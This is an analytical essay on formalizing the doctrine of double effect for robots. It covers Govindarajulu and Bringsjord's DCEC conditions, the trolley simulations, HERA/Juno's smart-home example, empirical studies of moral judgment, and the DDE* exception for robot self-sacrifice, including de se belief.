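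The version of F1 above corrects an apparent misprint. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's preprint has a second negation sign, Γ ⊬ ¬O(…), although the text beside it reads "not forbidden". Read literally, that formula would rule out any action that Γ proves permissible, such as opening a door. One repair is to remove the extra sign, which lets the robot act whenever nobody can prove a prohibition. The other is to change ⊬ to ⊢, which would require a proof that the action is not forbidden. This is closer to the group's 2006 proposal that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible. The second repair is more cautious, particularly with a slow prover, but it could leave the robot unable to do much.

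### Deleting the victim

DCEC had no way to express that one effect is a means to another, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defined the operator ▷ by a test. Take a harm f at time t₁ and a good effect g at a later time t₂, where Γ proves that both occur:

1. List every name that appears in f. For "P₃ is dead", the list contains only P₃.
2. Delete from Γ every formula that contains a name on the list. Call the result ⊗(Γ, f).
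3. See what follows about g. If ⊗(Γ, f) ⊢ ¬holds(g, t₂), the harm was a means to the good effect.

In other words, the reasoner imagines a world without the things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect disappears. The printed formula has another slip, using Γ − ⊗(Γ, f) instead of ⊗(Γ, f). Since ⊗ has already removed the formulas about the harm, subtracting its result from Γ leaves only those formulas, the opposite of what the text describes. The extra Γ seems to be in the conference version as well as the preprint.

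Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate the test with a stone thrown at a window. Without the stone the window would not break, so the throw is a means to the breakage, and the breakage is not merely a side effect. They admit that the intuition fails when the two effects share an object. If the first event is "hitting a window with a bat", the test also deletes the window, which then can't break whether or not there is a bat.

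This flaw is worse than the example suggests, because many actions harm the people they help. Suppose a robot nurse gives a patient a drug that cures an infection and makes the patient's hair fall out. The hair loss plays no part in the cure. But when the reasoner deletes every formula about the patient, it also deletes the cure, so the hair loss counts as a means and F4 forbids the drug. Similarly, the destruction of the rescue robot under the beam counts as a means to the rescue, because without the robot nobody stops the beam. The group's later version, DDE*, makes an exception for harm that the agent knows will fall on itself alone.

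### Two runaway trolleys

The simulations use two trolley cases. In both, a trolley is running along track 1 toward two people who can't get out of the way, P₁ at position 4 and P₂ at position 5. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley at position 3 to track 2, where it will kill a third person, P₃. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push P₃ onto track 1 at position 3, which will stop the trolley and kill P₃. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

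Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that the agent has a duty to save P₁ and P₂, and DCEC's duty rule then implies that the agent intends that the two never die. Nothing in either case yields an intention that P₃ die.

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
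| Result | complies | fails F4 |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. All three hold in both cases, and only F4 distinguishes them. If every formula that mentions P₃ is deleted from the switching case, the trolley still turns onto track 2 and spares the other two. In the pushing case, the same deletion removes the push, since it was a push of P₃, and the trolley runs on and kills both.

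As printed, F2 would reject the switch, because it counts only the fluents that the action starts or ends. Switching starts P₃'s death, at −1. It does not end the deaths of P₁ and P₂, because they have not begun, so the sum can't be positive. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran each case with and without the action to help compute F2, so presumably they compared the two outcomes. Two people die without the switch and one dies with it, a gain of 1, which is more than 0.5. The formula gives the same answer if α_T also includes every bad fluent that would have held had the agent done nothing. This change is also necessary for F3a, because no fluent in these cases has positive utility and the only good effect the agent can intend is preventing a death.

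F2 also adds up utilities over time, so a death counts again at every later moment. If the trolley moves one position per time step, switching takes no time, and the horizon is 10, then without the switch P₁ is dead from time 4 and P₂ from time 5, for a total of −13. With the switch, P₃ is dead from time 6, for a total of −5, so switching is better by 8. If three people were at P₃'s position, the total with the switch would be −15, and switching would fail, as it should. But with a horizon of 5 it would pass, because the check would stop before the trolley reached anyone on track 2. A robot whose horizon is too short therefore ignores slow harms. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the horizon as a knob and note that a longer one makes the doctrine stronger.

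### The smart home that would not evacuate

Several other groups have formalized the doctrine of double effect with simpler tools. Martin Mose Bentzen published a version in 2016 that defines permissibility using models rather than rules of proof. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called it an important first step but pointed out that it had no implementation. Bentzen soon worked with Felix Lindner and Bernhard Nebel on an implementation called HERA, a software library that can evaluate the same act by several ethical principles, including double effect. Its demonstration robot, IMMANUEL, discusses moral dilemmas with people.

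Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how the double-effect test works in Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. A model has variables for actions, background facts and consequences, each either true or false. Every consequence has one mechanism, a formula that determines when it occurs. Each variable can have a utility, and the modeler lists which consequences each action intends. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

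1. The action's own utility is not negative.
2. None of its intended consequences has negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has positive utility.
4. No negative consequence causes a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

For the fourth condition, the program uses a "but-for" test of causation. It flips the suspected cause from true to false, disconnects it from the mechanism that normally sets its value, and recalculates everything else. If the effect disappears, the program counts the flipped variable as the cause.

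Dennis and Fisher recount how this went wrong in a model of a smart home. There is a fire at night, and the home can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. People leave only if they can see, and they can see only if the lights are on. Their safety is worth +10. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity. The developers expected the home to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but the program ruled this out. If the lights had been off, nobody would have been safe, so a negative consequence was causing a positive one. (The model also breaks the second condition, since it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on.)

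The developers of Juno could not agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating the use of electricity as a separate, later consequence that does not itself help anyone to see. The program would then allow the evacuation. The two models differ only in which variable carries the −1. Dennis and Fisher conclude that stakeholder approval of a readable model is not enough, since many people would have approved the original one.

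Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's F4 would probably block the same evacuation, because nobody could leave without the lights. Both versions treat anything with negative utility as a harm, but the traditional doctrine is about grave harms such as death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people often cause lesser harms as a means without doing wrong. To find a cavity, for example, a dentist may probe a tooth until it hurts. Applying F4 only to harms above some level of severity would get everyone out of the house, but someone would have to set that level.

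Two other groups used logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules and a solver works out what follows. In 2015, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia wrote a simplified event calculus in this style and added a model of causality that avoided counterfactuals, so that a solver could reason about an agent's ethical responsibility in trolley cases. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya instead used counterfactuals to test whether a harm is a means, by asking what would have happened without the harm.

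Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that both systems are extensional, so they can misrepresent beliefs and intentions, as in the example of the detective and the killer. A pilot who intends to hit a certain truck would count as intending to hit a truck full of refugees, even if the pilot didn't know refugees were in it. This is a good reason to use DCEC when the agent has incomplete information. But in the two trolley simulations, the agent knows everything relevant, so a simpler system could have reached the same verdicts.

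### How much of the harm does the agent intend?

Philosophers have long worried that an agent can describe almost any harm as a side effect. A terror bomber could argue that the plan only requires the civilians to seem dead until the war is over, so their actual deaths are a side effect. This is called the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the agent's means that it seems absurd to call them unintended, but philosophers haven't agreed on how close a harm must be to count as intended. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that on the narrowest reading of "intended means" the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

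Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, proposed asking whether the agent intends to involve the victim in a way that serves the plan and in fact brings harm, rather than whether the agent intends the harm itself. The terror bomber fails this test even if fake deaths would have been enough, because the plan uses the civilians. Quinn's justification is roughly Kantian, in that an agent with such a plan presumes that the victims are available for the agent's purposes. McMahan criticizes Quinn's version, and it does have difficulty with self-sacrifice. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade also uses somebody's body to save others, though the body is his own.

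Formal models have to settle this problem. In the pushing case, strictly speaking, the agent needs P₃'s body to stop the trolley, not P₃'s death. A HERA-style model could therefore permit the push. If the modeler writes that the trolley stops when a body is on the track, then changing "P₃ is dead" to false makes no difference to P₁ and P₂. To get the usual verdict against pushing, the modeler has to assign the negative utility to P₃'s being hit and make the trolley's stopping depend on that. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test avoids this difficulty because it deletes the person rather than the death. This makes it closer to Quinn's version than to the traditional doctrine, but it is cruder than Quinn's because it doesn't check whether the agent's plan uses the person, as the case of the robot nurse's patient shows.

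### Do intentions make an act wrong?

Some critics, including the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, deny that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. In their view, a bad intention reveals a fault in how the agent deliberated. If a commander has good grounds for a tactical raid and then learns that the pilot is looking forward to the civilian deaths, the commander may want a different pilot, but the case for the raid is as strong as before.

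Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use an example of two self-driving cars to argue that a checker needs access to a machine's intentions, but the example also shows a problem with blocking every noncompliant action. Each car has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. The first car's action complies with the doctrine of double effect. The second car's does not, because that car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. If a filter blocked every noncompliant action, the second car would have no permitted action. The filter would block hitting the dog because of the car's intention and hitting the person because of the utilities, even though hitting the dog is clearly better.

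One reply is to make permissibility depend on possible intentions, so that an act is permissible if somebody could do it with a good intention, whatever this agent intends. Frugé (2018) argues that this fails because there is no reason to favor possible good intentions over possible bad ones. A better reply for machines is to use F3b to judge the car rather than the action. An engineer who learns that a car intends to kill dogs has learned how it will behave on an empty road with a dog on the shoulder, and should take it out of service. Scanlon could accept that, but it means the intention conditions work better for inspecting a machine before it is deployed than for filtering its actions at each moment.

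### The loop and the triple effect

In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, so a switched trolley would still kill the people there if it didn't hit a person on the loop and stop. Hitting that person is therefore the means of saving the others. The doctrine of double effect (DDE) forbids switching the trolley, yet many philosophers think it is permissible.

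The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to account for such cases. She distinguishes acting in order to produce an effect from acting because the effect will occur. An agent who switches the trolley onto the loop does so to get it away from the people in front of it, and would not do so if it were going to come back and hit them. The agent acts because the trolley will hit the person on the loop, but not in order to make it hit that person.

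Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the triple effect as allowing harm as a means so long as the agent does not explicitly intend it, and they write that their formalization covers it through C4, presumably by dropping that condition. But F4 was the only condition that the push failed, so without it the agent may push P₃ in front of the trolley, which Kamm did not mean to allow. This happens because the simulated agent derives its intentions from its duties alone. It intends to save two people because it has a duty to save them, but the logic attributes to it no intentions about the steps of its plan. If one added a rule that an agent intends every step its plan depends on, the push would fail again, but so would the switch on the loop. Separating the two cases requires Kamm's distinction between "in order to" and "because", which DCEC has no operator to express.

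Someone who prefers to keep F4 can accept that switching the trolley on the loop is wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, eventually argued that a bystander should not switch the trolley even in the ordinary case.

### Do people judge by double effect?

The main evidence that they do comes from Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman and their colleagues. In 2007, they reported how a large number of participants had judged trolley problems drawn from a set of 19. About 85% thought it permissible to switch the trolley, but only about 12% thought it permissible to push a man in front of it. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the choices fitted DDE regardless of the participants' backgrounds and the order of the dilemmas. In 2006, Cushman, Liane Young and Hauser had found that people judge harm to be worse when it is used as a means than when it is a side effect, but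 that few can state this principle when asked to justify their answers.

Pushing also involves physical force at close range, so comparing it with switching is not a clean test of DDE. Hauser's group ran a better test with two other scenarios. In one, the trolley would hit a man on a loop, and his body would stop it. In the other, a heavy object behind the man would stop it, so his death was only a side effect. About 56% approved of switching in the first scenario and about 72% in the second. Using the man as a means made a difference of about 16 percentage points, compared with 73 between switching and pushing. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2009 that many more people approve of dropping the man onto the track through a trapdoor, by remote control, than of pushing him. DDE treats these two acts alike, so much of the disapproval of pushing must come from something else.

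There is also evidence that moral judgments influence judgments of intention, not only the reverse. In experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, people were more likely to call a result intentional if they disapproved of it. In a trolley example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people would say that an agent who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower intends the workman's death, but that an agent who does the same to save five people merely foresees it. If people decide what is permissible first and describe the intention afterward, their judgments would fit DDE even if they never used it. A prover derives intentions by fixed rules, so it doesn't have this bias, but the people who write its premises do.

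Even a firm finding about how people judge one another might not apply to robots. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues showed participants a dilemma of this kind in which either a human or a robot had to choose. Participants were more likely to expect the robot to sacrifice one person for several, and blamed it more than the human if it didn't. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite this study to show the need for rigorous models of DDE. The study also counts against their argument that a robot should follow DDE because people do, since people seem to want something closer to consequentialism from a robot.

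The trolley cases also omit most of what makes such decisions hard in practice. The bystander at the switch has no special duty to anyone on either track, while a self-driving car may well have one to its passengers. Pedestrians on a sidewalk haven't accepted the risks that drivers have. The simulations' utility function assigns −1 to every death, so it doesn't reflect these differences. A modeler could give some deaths more weight than others, but DDE doesn't specify what the weights should be.

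## What distinguishes true self-sacrifice, and how has it been formalised?

An agent sacrifices itself when it knowingly accepts its own destruction, or some other grave harm, to spare others. Many people admire such acts, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 formalization of the doctrine of double effect (DDE) forbids some of the clearest examples. Their group at Rensselaer therefore wrote an amended version, DDE*.

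Suppose the trolley is running toward P₁ and P₂, and the agent is standing beside the track with nobody else in reach. The agent can stop the trolley by jumping onto the track at position 3, but the jump will kill the agent. One death replaces two, a gain of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5. The agent has a duty to save the two people, and nothing in the case yields an intention to die. The remaining condition, F4, forbids using harm as a means. To check it, the reasoner deletes every formula that mentions the agent. This removes the jump, so the trolley runs on and both people die. The agent's death therefore counts as a means to the rescue, and the jump fails F4 for the same reason that pushing P₃ does.

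The jump and the push cause the same number of deaths and stop the trolley in the same way. They differ only in whose body stops it, and none of the conditions F1 to F4 depends on that. Govindarajulu and colleagues accept that DDE "cannot account for instances of self-sacrifice".

### Do people judge a jump differently from a push?

Trolley experiments usually exclude the jump by stipulating that the person deciding is too light to stop the trolley. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, made it an option. For their first study they recruited 122 undergraduates, 98 of them at a technical university in India and the rest at a university in the American Midwest. Each student read four scenarios from the position of the person deciding, and rated the intervention from 1 (completely disapprove) to 6 (completely approve). These were the average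 ratings:

| | The person deciding dies | Somebody else dies |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Footbridge | 3.78 | 3.31 |

In the switch case, who died made no real difference to the students' ratings. In the footbridge case, they rated jumping about half a point higher than pushing, and about as high as using the switch. So the usual gap between harm as a means and harm as a side effect nearly vanished when the agent was the one harmed. But the effect was small, and the average rating for jumping, 3.78, was barely above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so on average the students tolerated the jump more than they admired it.

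The second study tested whether people approve of any great cost to the agent or only of harm to the agent's own person. Someone who gives up a child pays a terrible price, so if cost were what mattered, people should approve of that too. Sachdeva and colleagues asked 364 students in Iran and 58 in the United States to rate sacrifices in seven situations, on a scale from −3 to 3. Sacrificing oneself averaged 0.82, sacrificing a stranger −0.14, and sacrificing a close relative −0.67. This favors a narrow exception to DDE, for harm to the agent and not for harm to people the agent loves. (Sachdeva and colleagues report no difference between the two countries. However, the test statistics they print would normally count as significant, so either the numbers or the conclusion must be wrong.)

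In the third study, 186 people recruited online, mostly from India and the United States, saw drawings of the footbridge case. They preferred the jump (average rating 4.44) to the push (3.47) only when the drawing and text put them in the agent's place. The preference disappeared when they saw somebody else jump. This casts doubt on the hope that the public will admire a self-sacrificing robot, since people will nearly always watch the robot from outside.

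Approving of a sacrifice is also different from being willing to make one. *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Swann, Gómez and colleagues, 2014) reports that most people see moral virtue in sacrificing oneself to save others, but few endorse doing it. In an earlier experiment by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser, participants could send a trolley toward another person, send it toward themselves, or do nothing. About 48% chose the other person and 33% chose themselves.

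All of these choices were hypothetical. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* describes an experiment with real electric shocks, in which most people gave up more money to reduce a stranger's pain than to reduce their own. But people may not be as willing to accept pain to benefit others, judging by the title of a later study, *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017). Overall, the evidence supports a logic that permits self-sacrifice much more strongly than one that expects it.

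### What DDE* changes

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord developed DDE* with Rikhiya Ghosh and Matthew Peveler. In the informal version that Govindarajulu and colleagues give, three of the conditions change:

- **C1.** At the time of the action, the agent believes that the action is not forbidden.
- **C2.** At that time, the agent believes that the net utility of the action is greater than some positive threshold γ.
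- **C4.** The agent does not use the bad effects as a means to the good ones, unless it knows that the bad effects are confined to itself.

The other conditions are unchanged. The agent must intend only good effects (C3a) and none of the harm (C3b), and if there is harm, it must prefer not to have had to act (C5).

The exception in C4 permits the jump. Quinn's objection to presuming that a victim is available for one's purposes suggests a justification for this exception, because someone who jumps in front of a trolley makes no such presumption about anybody else.

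The other change is that C1 and C2 now depend on what the agent believes when it acts. If the rescue robot mistakes two coats under the beam for people, it can destroy itself for nothing and still comply with DDE*. That seems right for judging the robot's reasoning, but compliance with DDE* doesn't show that an action did any good. C1 is also safer than the condition it replaces when the prover is slow, because the robot must come to believe that the action is allowed, and a timeout is not enough.

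C4 requires knowledge rather than belief, and in DCEC an agent can know only what is true. Suppose the robot props up the beam with its own body and what it thinks is a rolled-up carpet, but the "carpet" is actually an unconscious person in a blanket. The robot believes that only it will be harmed, but it doesn't know this, because the belief is false. An investigator who later unrolls the blanket can conclude that the robot violated C4. The robot's own prover would have approved the action, since DCEC treats whatever an agent perceives as known. The exception is therefore only as reliable as the robot's evidence that nobody else is involved, and it is hard to establish from sensor data that something is absent.

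### Knowing that it is oneself

The last two words of C4, "to itself", are harder to formalize than they look. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, he follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, who is Perry himself. He may already believe that the shopper with the torn bag is making a mess, and that belief is about him, but he won't check his own cart until he thinks "I am making a mess". Philosophers call this second belief a de se belief, a belief about oneself held as being about oneself.

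Molyneux and Teller show in *Modeling De Se Belief* that the same distinction applies to actions. In one of their cases, Perry works for a lottery and mails the winnings to a Mr. Perry without realizing that he is the winner. He acts to make Perry rich, and he is Perry, yet the act isn't selfish, though it would be if he knew.

A robot's act is not true self-sacrifice unless the robot knows that it is the one being sacrificed. Suppose a rescue robot is unit 7 in a fleet, but a fault has erased its record of its own number. It calculates that unit 7 is the right size to hold up a beam and will be crushed, and it sends the order "unit 7, go under the beam" over the network. Its own body then starts to move. The robot has caused its own destruction for a good purpose, and it knew what would happen to unit 7. But it thought it was sending another robot, and it would have given the same order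 if it had been unit 12.

DDE* gives the right answer here if the logic distinguishes "unit 7" from "myself". The robot is unit 7, and it knows that the harm will be confined to unit 7. But as with the detective and Moe, DCEC doesn't let a program replace "unit 7" with "myself" inside "knows", so the exception doesn't apply and the order fails C4.

The group marks de se beliefs with a star, following the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, so that in a belief of agent I, the term I* means "I myself". Molyneux and Teller would probably say that a star labels the distinction without explaining it. They make a similar complaint about David Lewis, who analyzed de se belief as ascribing a property to oneself but didn't explain what it takes to ascribe something to oneself rather than to a person who happens to be oneself. They give a functional explanation, in which a belief counts as de se because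 of how it triggers action in the agent that has it. They sketch a simple design for a robot with such beliefs and conclude that this aspect of having a self involves nothing mysterious. On their account, the robot would need an internal symbol wired to its own sensors and motors, so that "I* am on fire" makes it reach for the extinguisher.

### The robot that worked out which pill it got

RAIR Lab had been working on de se beliefs in robots for several years before DDE*. Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, describe two demonstrations. One is a version of the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognizes its reflection by wiping a mark off its own head. The robot, Cogito, has an axiom that any agent who copies its movements twice at the same moment is its reflection. It waves left, then right, and identifies the figure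 in the mirror. Another axiom carries it from the reflection to itself. When the robot sees a red splotch on an agent that it takes for its reflection, it can infer this formula:

B(I, now, holds(red-splotched(I*), now))

In words, Cogito believes that it itself has a red splotch. It doesn't want one, so it wipes its forehead. Cogito's programmers wrote the rule that lets it step from "that one" to "me", which the robot with the erased number could not do.

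The other demonstration is a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Each of three robots receives a pill. Two of the pills make a robot unable to speak, and the third is a placebo. In 2015 the lab ran the test on three small humanoid robots, with a tap on the head instead of a pill:

1. The robots know that whoever gets a dumbing pill cannot speak afterward.
2. The tester has secretly muted two of them, and asks all three which pill they received.
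3. Each tries to prove that it didn't get a dumbing pill, fails, and tries to say "I don't know".
4. Only the third robot makes a sound. It hears itself and adds to its knowledge that it itself has just spoken.
5. A robot with a dumbing pill could not have spoken, so the third robot tries the proof again, succeeds, and announces that it knows after all.

The fourth step needs a de se belief, because hearing that somebody said "I don't know" would prove nothing. In the simulated version, however, the lab supplied this belief directly as a formula and did not model how a robot recognizes its own voice. The published proof also seems to have a gap in its treatment of self-reference. The question is about a robot named R₃ and the new knowledge is about I*, so the reasoner needs the premise that R₃ is I*, which isn't listed. Bringsjord and colleagues themselves stress that, in DCEC, a belief about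 I* alone proves nothing about any named individual.

Bringsjord doesn't believe that these robots are self-conscious, and has long argued that no machine can be. The tests concern only the logical structure of thoughts about oneself, which is all that C4 needs. In 2015 the lab had not yet worked out systematically what such thoughts contribute to moral reasoning, and DDE* gives them a specific role. But in 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues published their proof procedure for a simplified calculus that lacks the de se operators they list as a requirement for C4, so a prover limited to that calculus could not check the exception.

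### The beam in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from the group. Each human death counts as −1, the loss of the robot counts as −r, and the threshold is 0.5. Each outcome is compared with what happens if the robot does nothing, and each loss counts once. If the robot is lost saving n people, the gain is n − r, so C2 requires r < n − 0.5. Saving two people is permitted if r is below 1.5, and saving one only if r is below 0.5.

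| Loss of the robot (r) | Gain from saving two | Gain from saving one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8, permitted | 0.8, permitted |
| 1 | 1, permitted | 0, not permitted |
| 1.4 | 0.6, permitted | −0.4, not permitted |
| 1.6 | 0.4, not permitted | −0.6, not permitted |

Suppose r is 0.2, and the robot believes it is not forbidden to go under the beam. It intends that the two people live, doesn't intend its own destruction, and would rather the beam were not falling. Its body is the means of saving them, but it knows that only it will be crushed. It therefore meets every condition of DDE*. If it shoved a bystander under the beam instead, the gain would be 2 − 1 = 1, enough for C2, but the action would fail C4 because it would harm somebody else.

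The row for r = 1 also applies to a human rescuer, whose life counts as much as anyone else's. DDE* permits her to die for two strangers but not for one person, even her own child, though few people would condemn a mother for doing so. The threshold makes sense when an agent imposes harm on others, because it stops the agent from using them for a trivial gain. It is less clear why it should apply equally to harm she accepts for herself. One could let agents discount their own losses, but the discount would have to be larger than half, because counting her death at half weight gives a gain of exactly 0.5 for saving one person, which does not exceed the threshold.

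Now suppose that an overseer orders the robot to volunteer. The result is the same, because none of the conditions depends on whether the agent acted freely. DDE* therefore can't distinguish a volunteer from a conscript, although most people would want a definition of true self-sacrifice to do so. Obeying the order passes C4, but giving it fails, because the overseer also uses the robot's destruction as a means and doesn't bear the harm. The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes a similar point about a soldier and a grenade, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If somebody shoves the soldier onto it, we would certainly say that person intended the harm. All this assumes that losing a robot harms the robot itself and not merely its owner.

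### Does the hero intend to die?

C4 lets an agent use its own destruction as a means, but C3b forbids the agent to intend any bad effect. If agents intend the means they choose, every sacrifice that needs the exception in C4 would fail C3b, so the exception would be useless.

Defenders of DDE traditionally answer that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield the others and merely foresees his death. McMahan describes an equally fine distinction in a case of self-defense where the only way to stop an attacker is to use a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would say that the defender can intend to incapacitate the attacker while foreseeing that the flames will kill him.

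The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the soldier's death is unintended. He chooses to lie on the grenade because his body will absorb the blast, so he lowers the risk to the others by exposing himself to a very high risk of death. He may not want to die for its own sake, but the same is true of someone who commits suicide to end their suffering, and most people who kill for a further purpose don't want the death for its own sake either. If this were enough to make a harm unintended, the doctrine of double effect (DDE) would hardly forbid anything.

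The conflict never arises in the group's 2017 program, because the program derives intentions only from duties and the agent has no duty to die. The conditions are consistent with one another only because the program's treatment of intention is so limited.

A better way to reconcile C3b with C4 is to separate the robot's body from its destruction. The robot needs its body to hold up the beam, but it doesn't need to be crushed. If its frame turned out to be stronger than expected, the rescue would go just as well. So the robot can use its body as a means without intending to be destroyed. C4 raises a problem only because the group's test for means deletes everything about the robot, not just its destruction. A finer test would permit the robot's action without any exception, but it would also permit pushing P₃, for the same reason. Forbidding the push while permitting the jump therefore requires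 both the crude test and the exception.

This solution doesn't cover cases in which harm to the robot is the means of protecting others. Suppose a captured robot has a list of houses where refugees are hiding, and it burns out its own memory so that its captors can't read the list. The plan works only if the memory is destroyed, so the robot has to intend the damage, and C3b forbids an act that looks like a model of self-sacrifice. Extending the exception to C3b would permit the act, but would also clear a robot that wanted to be destroyed and saw a falling beam as an opportunity. The exception would have to allow an agent to intend its own harm as a means but never as an end, and DCEC's intention operator doesn't distinguish the two.

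DDE* may also permit too much. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that people would praise a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save five others, but would find it aberrant if a healthy soldier donated all his organs to save the same five. Yet the donation has a net gain of 5 − 1 = 4, and physically harms only the donor. *Double effect donation or bodily respect?* responds to Charles Camosy and Joseph Vukov, two ethicists who defend such donations as akin to martyrdom. It agrees that a donor can give a vital organ while foreseeing death and not intending it, but argues that the act is still wrong because it disrespects the integrity of the body. In DDE*, this objection could only fall under C1, so the robot's overseers would have to add a specific prohibition that the rest of the doctrine would not help them identify.

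### Is any loss confined to one agent?

Very few losses affect only one person. Soldiers have families, and a rescue robot may have other people to look after. Suppose the robot also runs a ventilator for a patient, who will die if the robot is crushed. The gain from saving two people is then 2 − r − 1, so C2 permits it only if r is below 0.5.

Whether C4 permits it depends on how one reads "the bad effects are confined to itself". If this means all the bad effects of the action, the patient's death rules out the exception, and the robot must let the two people die even if r is close to zero. The same reading would forbid nearly every human self-sacrifice, because somebody usually grieves. If it means only the bad effects that serve as a means, the exception still applies. The patient's death doesn't help to hold up the beam, so it is a side effect and is weighed under C2 like any other.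 The second reading is the sensible one, because the patient then has exactly the same status as the person on the side track under ordinary DDE.

C2 can also include grief, as long as it counts both the grief a rescue causes and the grief it prevents. Suppose a human rescuer dies to save two people, each of the three has six close relatives, and each relative's grief counts as −0.1. The rescuer's death subtracts 0.6 from the gain, but sparing the twelve relatives of the people saved adds 1.2, so the gain rises from 1 to 1.6. Counting only the grief for the rescuer would reduce the gain to 0.4 and rule out the rescue.

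Even on the sensible reading, a checker for DDE* that used the 2017 test for means could give different verdicts depending on which names appear in the description of the harm. If the programmer writes the patient's death as "the patient is dead", the reasoner deletes only the patient, the rescue still succeeds, and the death is a side effect. If the programmer writes "the patient has lost the robot's care", the description also names the robot. The reasoner then deletes the robot too, the beam falls, and the patient's loss counts as a means. Since that loss isn't the robot's, C4 forbids the rescue. "Maria grieves" and "Maria grieves for the robot" differ in the same way. As with the smart home that would not evacuate, the verdict can depend on wording that nobody chose for ethical reasons.

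### Measuring willingness instead

Viacheslav Abrosimov approached robot sacrifice from engineering rather than moral philosophy. *The property of agent's sacrifice* (Abrosimov, 2016) considers a group of agents with a shared task, in which one may have to do something that prevents it from functioning afterward. Abrosimov starts from a standard design in which agents have beliefs, desires and intentions, and adds a commitment to the group and an "emotion" of sacrifice. He measures an agent's sacrifice by adding its commitment to the group, how far it believes that sacrificing itself is reasonable, and its intention to complete the task. Each is a fuzzy number, which represents a vague amount such as "about 0.7" by specifying how well each exact value fits. The agents negotiate over which of them will sacrifice itself. Abrosimov simulated three types of agent with different measures, called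 altruists, pragmatists and egoists.

A sum allows a high value on one quantity to make up for a low value on another. For example, a hypothetical agent with commitment of 0.9, belief of 0.1 and intention of 0.9 has the same total, 1.9, as one with values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. But the first agent is strongly committed to a sacrifice it believes is nearly pointless. DDE* doesn't allow this trade-off, because an action must meet every condition. An agent that believed its sacrifice would achieve nothing would fail C2, however committed it was.

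DDE* does not determine which of several robots should go under the beam if each of them may. *Sacrifice as Paradigm of Robot Behavior in Group* (Mochalkin and Abrosimov, 2019) considers robots working together in a conflict, where the group often has to give up one or more of its members. A designer could combine the two methods, using DDE* to determine which robots may sacrifice themselves and Abrosimov's measure to choose among them. However, the chosen robot would still have to offer itself. If the others selected it and sent it, they would be acting like the overseer who orders a volunteer, and would fail C4.

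## Does a robot have anything to sacrifice, and can it be bound to do so?

DDE* treats the robot's destruction as a harm to the robot, not only to whoever paid for it. If nothing can harm a robot, it can still do a great deal of good by letting itself be destroyed, but most philosophers who have written on the subject would not call that self-sacrifice.

### A loss the agent sees coming

Overvold (1980), in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, held that self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed and contrary to the agent's self-interest. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, explains that this requires the agent to expect to lose well-being by the act, do it voluntarily, and have a workable alternative that it correctly predicts would leave it better off. Well-being is how well a life goes for the one living it, so a car has none,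 even if its owner values it.

The loss is relative to the agent's other options, not to its situation beforehand. Archer (2016) points out in *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* that cutting one's losses is not a sacrifice. If a falling ceiling will crush the robot wherever it stands, the robot gives up nothing by standing where its body shields someone. Archer also recognizes a weaker kind of sacrifice, which leaves the agent worse off in some respect but perhaps better off overall. The footballer Lionel Messi said he made sacrifices by leaving his family in Argentina as a boy to play for Barcelona. The word fits even if the move improved his life overall, but in that case Archer would not call it self-sacrifice.

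None of Overvold's three conditions involves anyone else, so someone who stays out drinking, knowing that going to bed would be better for them, could meet them all. The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, suggested that the agent must also believe it is acting for another's benefit. But helping others isn't self-sacrifice unless the agent also loses something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man too ill to use his theater ticket acts purely altruistically, but loses nothing, when he calls the box office so that somebody else can have it.

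Connie Rosati argues that the loss must also be a loss of self, as when people give up their lives, their limbs, or the projects and relationships they are most attached to. But she thinks such an act can still advance the agent's own good, which Overvold's conditions rule out. If a firefighter loses a leg saving a child and her life is better for having done it, she sacrificed herself on Rosati's account but not on Overvold's.

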